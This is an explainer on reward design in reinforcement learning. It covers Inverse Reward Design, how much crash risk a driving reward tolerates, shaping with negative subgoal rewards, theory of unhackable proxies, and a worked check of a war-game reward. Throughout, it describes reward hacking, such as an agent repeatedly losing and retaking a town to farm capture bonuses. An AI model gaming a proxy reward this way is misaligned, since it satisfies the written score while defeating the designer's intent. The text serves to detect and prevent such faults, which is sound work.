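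Overfitting also makes it harder to compare algorithms fairly, because the algorithm used to tune the reward has an advantage. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and another to aid training, which can change with the algorithm.

### Reading a reward as evidence

Another response to faulty rewards is to build agents that take them less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. The agent uses this assumption to estimate how likely each possible intended reward is.

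In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and there is none on the training map. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behaviour on that map, so the robot can't tell from the written reward which one the designer meant, and it treats both as possible. When it meets lava on a new map, it plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and goes around the lava.

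In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that maximised the written reward. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for another terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case would also make the robot avoid good things that are unfamiliar, such as a pot of gold.

Booth and colleagues' results support the basic idea, since many experts wrote rewards that were right for some layouts and wrong for others. They also point to a weakness in the method: the experts tended to make the same error, which its simple model of designers' errors doesn't account for. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach by having the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combining the rewards.

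### How much crash risk does a reward accept?

Faulty rewards are easy to identify in Hungry-Thirsty because it has a known true score. Driving has no agreed score, so *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) looks for errors that are obvious without one. It reviews 19 papers on driving agents and examines ten of the rewards in detail.

Their simplest check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nobody would choose the crash, but it earned the higher return under seven of the nine rewards they could compare this way. One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts only 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns about 501.

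For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If p is the chance of arriving safely, this is the value of p for which

return from staying parked = p × return from arriving + (1 − p) × return from crashing

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. The agent loses 0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and earns 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a crash happens halfway:

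- Arriving safely earns 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8.
- Crashing earns −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1.
- Waiting until the 20-second limit earns −100 × 0.01 = −1.

Solving −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or 0.835. Driving is therefore better than waiting when the crash risk is below 16.5%, or about one crash for every five successful crossings.

The step penalty accounts for much of this. Without it, the three returns would be 1, −10 and 0, and the acceptable risk would fall to 9.1%. To lower the acceptable risk to 1 in 10,000 while keeping the step penalty, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 18,000.

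A penalty that large may cause trouble in training because an untrained agent crashes often and may learn never to move, much as agents in Pommerman learned not to use bombs. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the collision penalty gradually to its proper value, but they advise against leaving it low permanently. By their rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's, though one was written for a racing game.

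Knox and colleagues also describe a problem with rewarding progress. Suppose a taxi service earns credit in proportion to the distance covered towards the destination. A service that always drops passengers off halfway earns the same credit as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but most passengers would choose the second. A reward for ground gained in a war game has the same flaw if advancing halfway is worth much less than half as much as winning.

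### Why useful subgoal rewards can be negative

Sowerby and colleagues start from the policy they want and have a program calculate rewards for it. The program looks for rewards that make the right action clearly better than the next best, even for an agent that discounts the future heavily. With these rewards, an agent doesn't have to look far ahead to choose correctly, which usually speeds up learning.

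One recommendation is to penalise each step rather than reward only the goal. In Q-learning with all value estimates starting at zero, a penalty lowers an action's estimate once the agent has tried it, so the agent tries something else. With only a goal reward, all the estimates stay at zero until the agent reaches the goal by chance.

This explanation depends on the learning method. GT Sophy's developers found that an agent penalized by a constant amount at every step never learned to complete the track.

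For subgoals, Sowerby and colleagues recommend rewards that rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. In their 60-state corridor, agents learned significantly faster with rising rewards than with the equal subgoal rewards that had slowed them down. When the program could set a reward for every state, it made all the rewards before the goal negative.

This is because an agent can collect a positive reward repeatedly. Suppose two neighbouring states each gave +0.06. With the corridor's discount factor of 0.95, going back and forth between them forever would be worth 0.06 / (1 − 0.95) = 1.2, more than the goal's reward of 1. If both rewards are negative, going back and forth loses points. States closer to the goal can still have smaller penalties, so the agent is always better off moving on.

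These results come from small environments and mostly from Q-learning. Booth and colleagues suggest that whether a reward leads to fast learning may depend on the algorithm it is used with.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

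They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot only decides which rooms to clean, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy includes.

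But this safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first gets a higher proxy reward (0.5 against 0), but the second is better for the owner (1 against 0.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite environment where random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves the ranking, and so does potential-based shaping if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. A milestone or territory bonus that changes the ranking is hackable in this sense.

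Even when the theorem applies, an agent may not exploit such a bonus, because training may never come near the policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They recommend testing the trained policy before using it, however sensible its reward looks.

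*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) sets a more realistic standard for designers to meet, which is that the reward they write should correlate with the true reward. However, the correlation may break down once training produces very different behaviour.

### Checking a war-game reward

No check can guarantee that a reward will work as intended, but a designer can find many faults by hand before training. Suppose a war game ends in a draw if it reaches 500 steps, and the designer gives +10 for a win, −10 for a loss, +2 for each capture of a town and −0.02 per step.

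The first check is to write down a few sample games, including some that a lazy or devious agent might play, and add up their returns:

| Game | Steps | Captures | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes three towns and wins | 200 | 3 | 12 |
| Takes three towns and holds them for a draw | 500 | 3 | −4 |
| Takes three towns, then keeps losing and retaking one | 500 | 12 | 14 |
| Takes three towns, attacks and loses | 200 | 3 | −8 |

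The game with the highest return is a draw in which one town changes hands repeatedly. A designer can find this kind of fault by checking whether the agent can undo and repeat the event that earns each bonus. Giving the bonus only once per town lowers that game's return to −4, the same as the other draw.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, score this comparison by computing Kendall's tau between a person's ranking of sample trajectories and the ranking by return. If the designer ranks the win first, the two draws equal and the loss last, the original reward scores 0.55 and the corrected one scores 1. In one study, 11 practitioners picked rewards that trained good Hungry-Thirsty agents 41% more often when they had access to this score. That is encouraging, though the study was small and tested choosing between rewards, not writing them.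 *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) studies the harder task of tuning rewards by hand.

The corrected reward can score perfectly on these four games and still have a fault, because none of them involves a gamble. Under this reward, attacking is better than holding the three towns whenever the chance of winning, p, is above 20%, the value at which 12p − 8(1 − p) = −4. The best policy is therefore to attack even when the chance of winning is 30%. A designer who would rather hold at those odds can reduce the step penalty. At 0.005 per step the threshold rises to 42.5%, and with no penalty it is 50%. Muslimani and colleagues' measure can detect such faults if the person also ranks gambles, such as a 30% chance of the win and a 70% chance of the loss.

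The same arithmetic works for a reward written by a language model. In ADMIRE, GPT-4o already writes part of the reward by listing milestones for phone agents. A model can draft rewards far faster than anyone can train agents on them, so it is useful to reject bad drafts without training.

Other faults appear only in training. To catch them, the designer needs to record the agent's behaviour, train with several random seeds, and track a score independent of the reward, such as the win rate. The tests should include maps unlike the ones the designer had in mind, since the Hungry-Thirsty reward in the table failed only when food and water were far apart.

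Training with a second algorithm shows whether the reward was overfit to the first. If the agent still plays badly, the designer can compare the returns of its games with those of the sample games that show the intended play. If the agent's games have a higher return, the reward is at fault. If they have a lower return, training has not yet found the best strategy.
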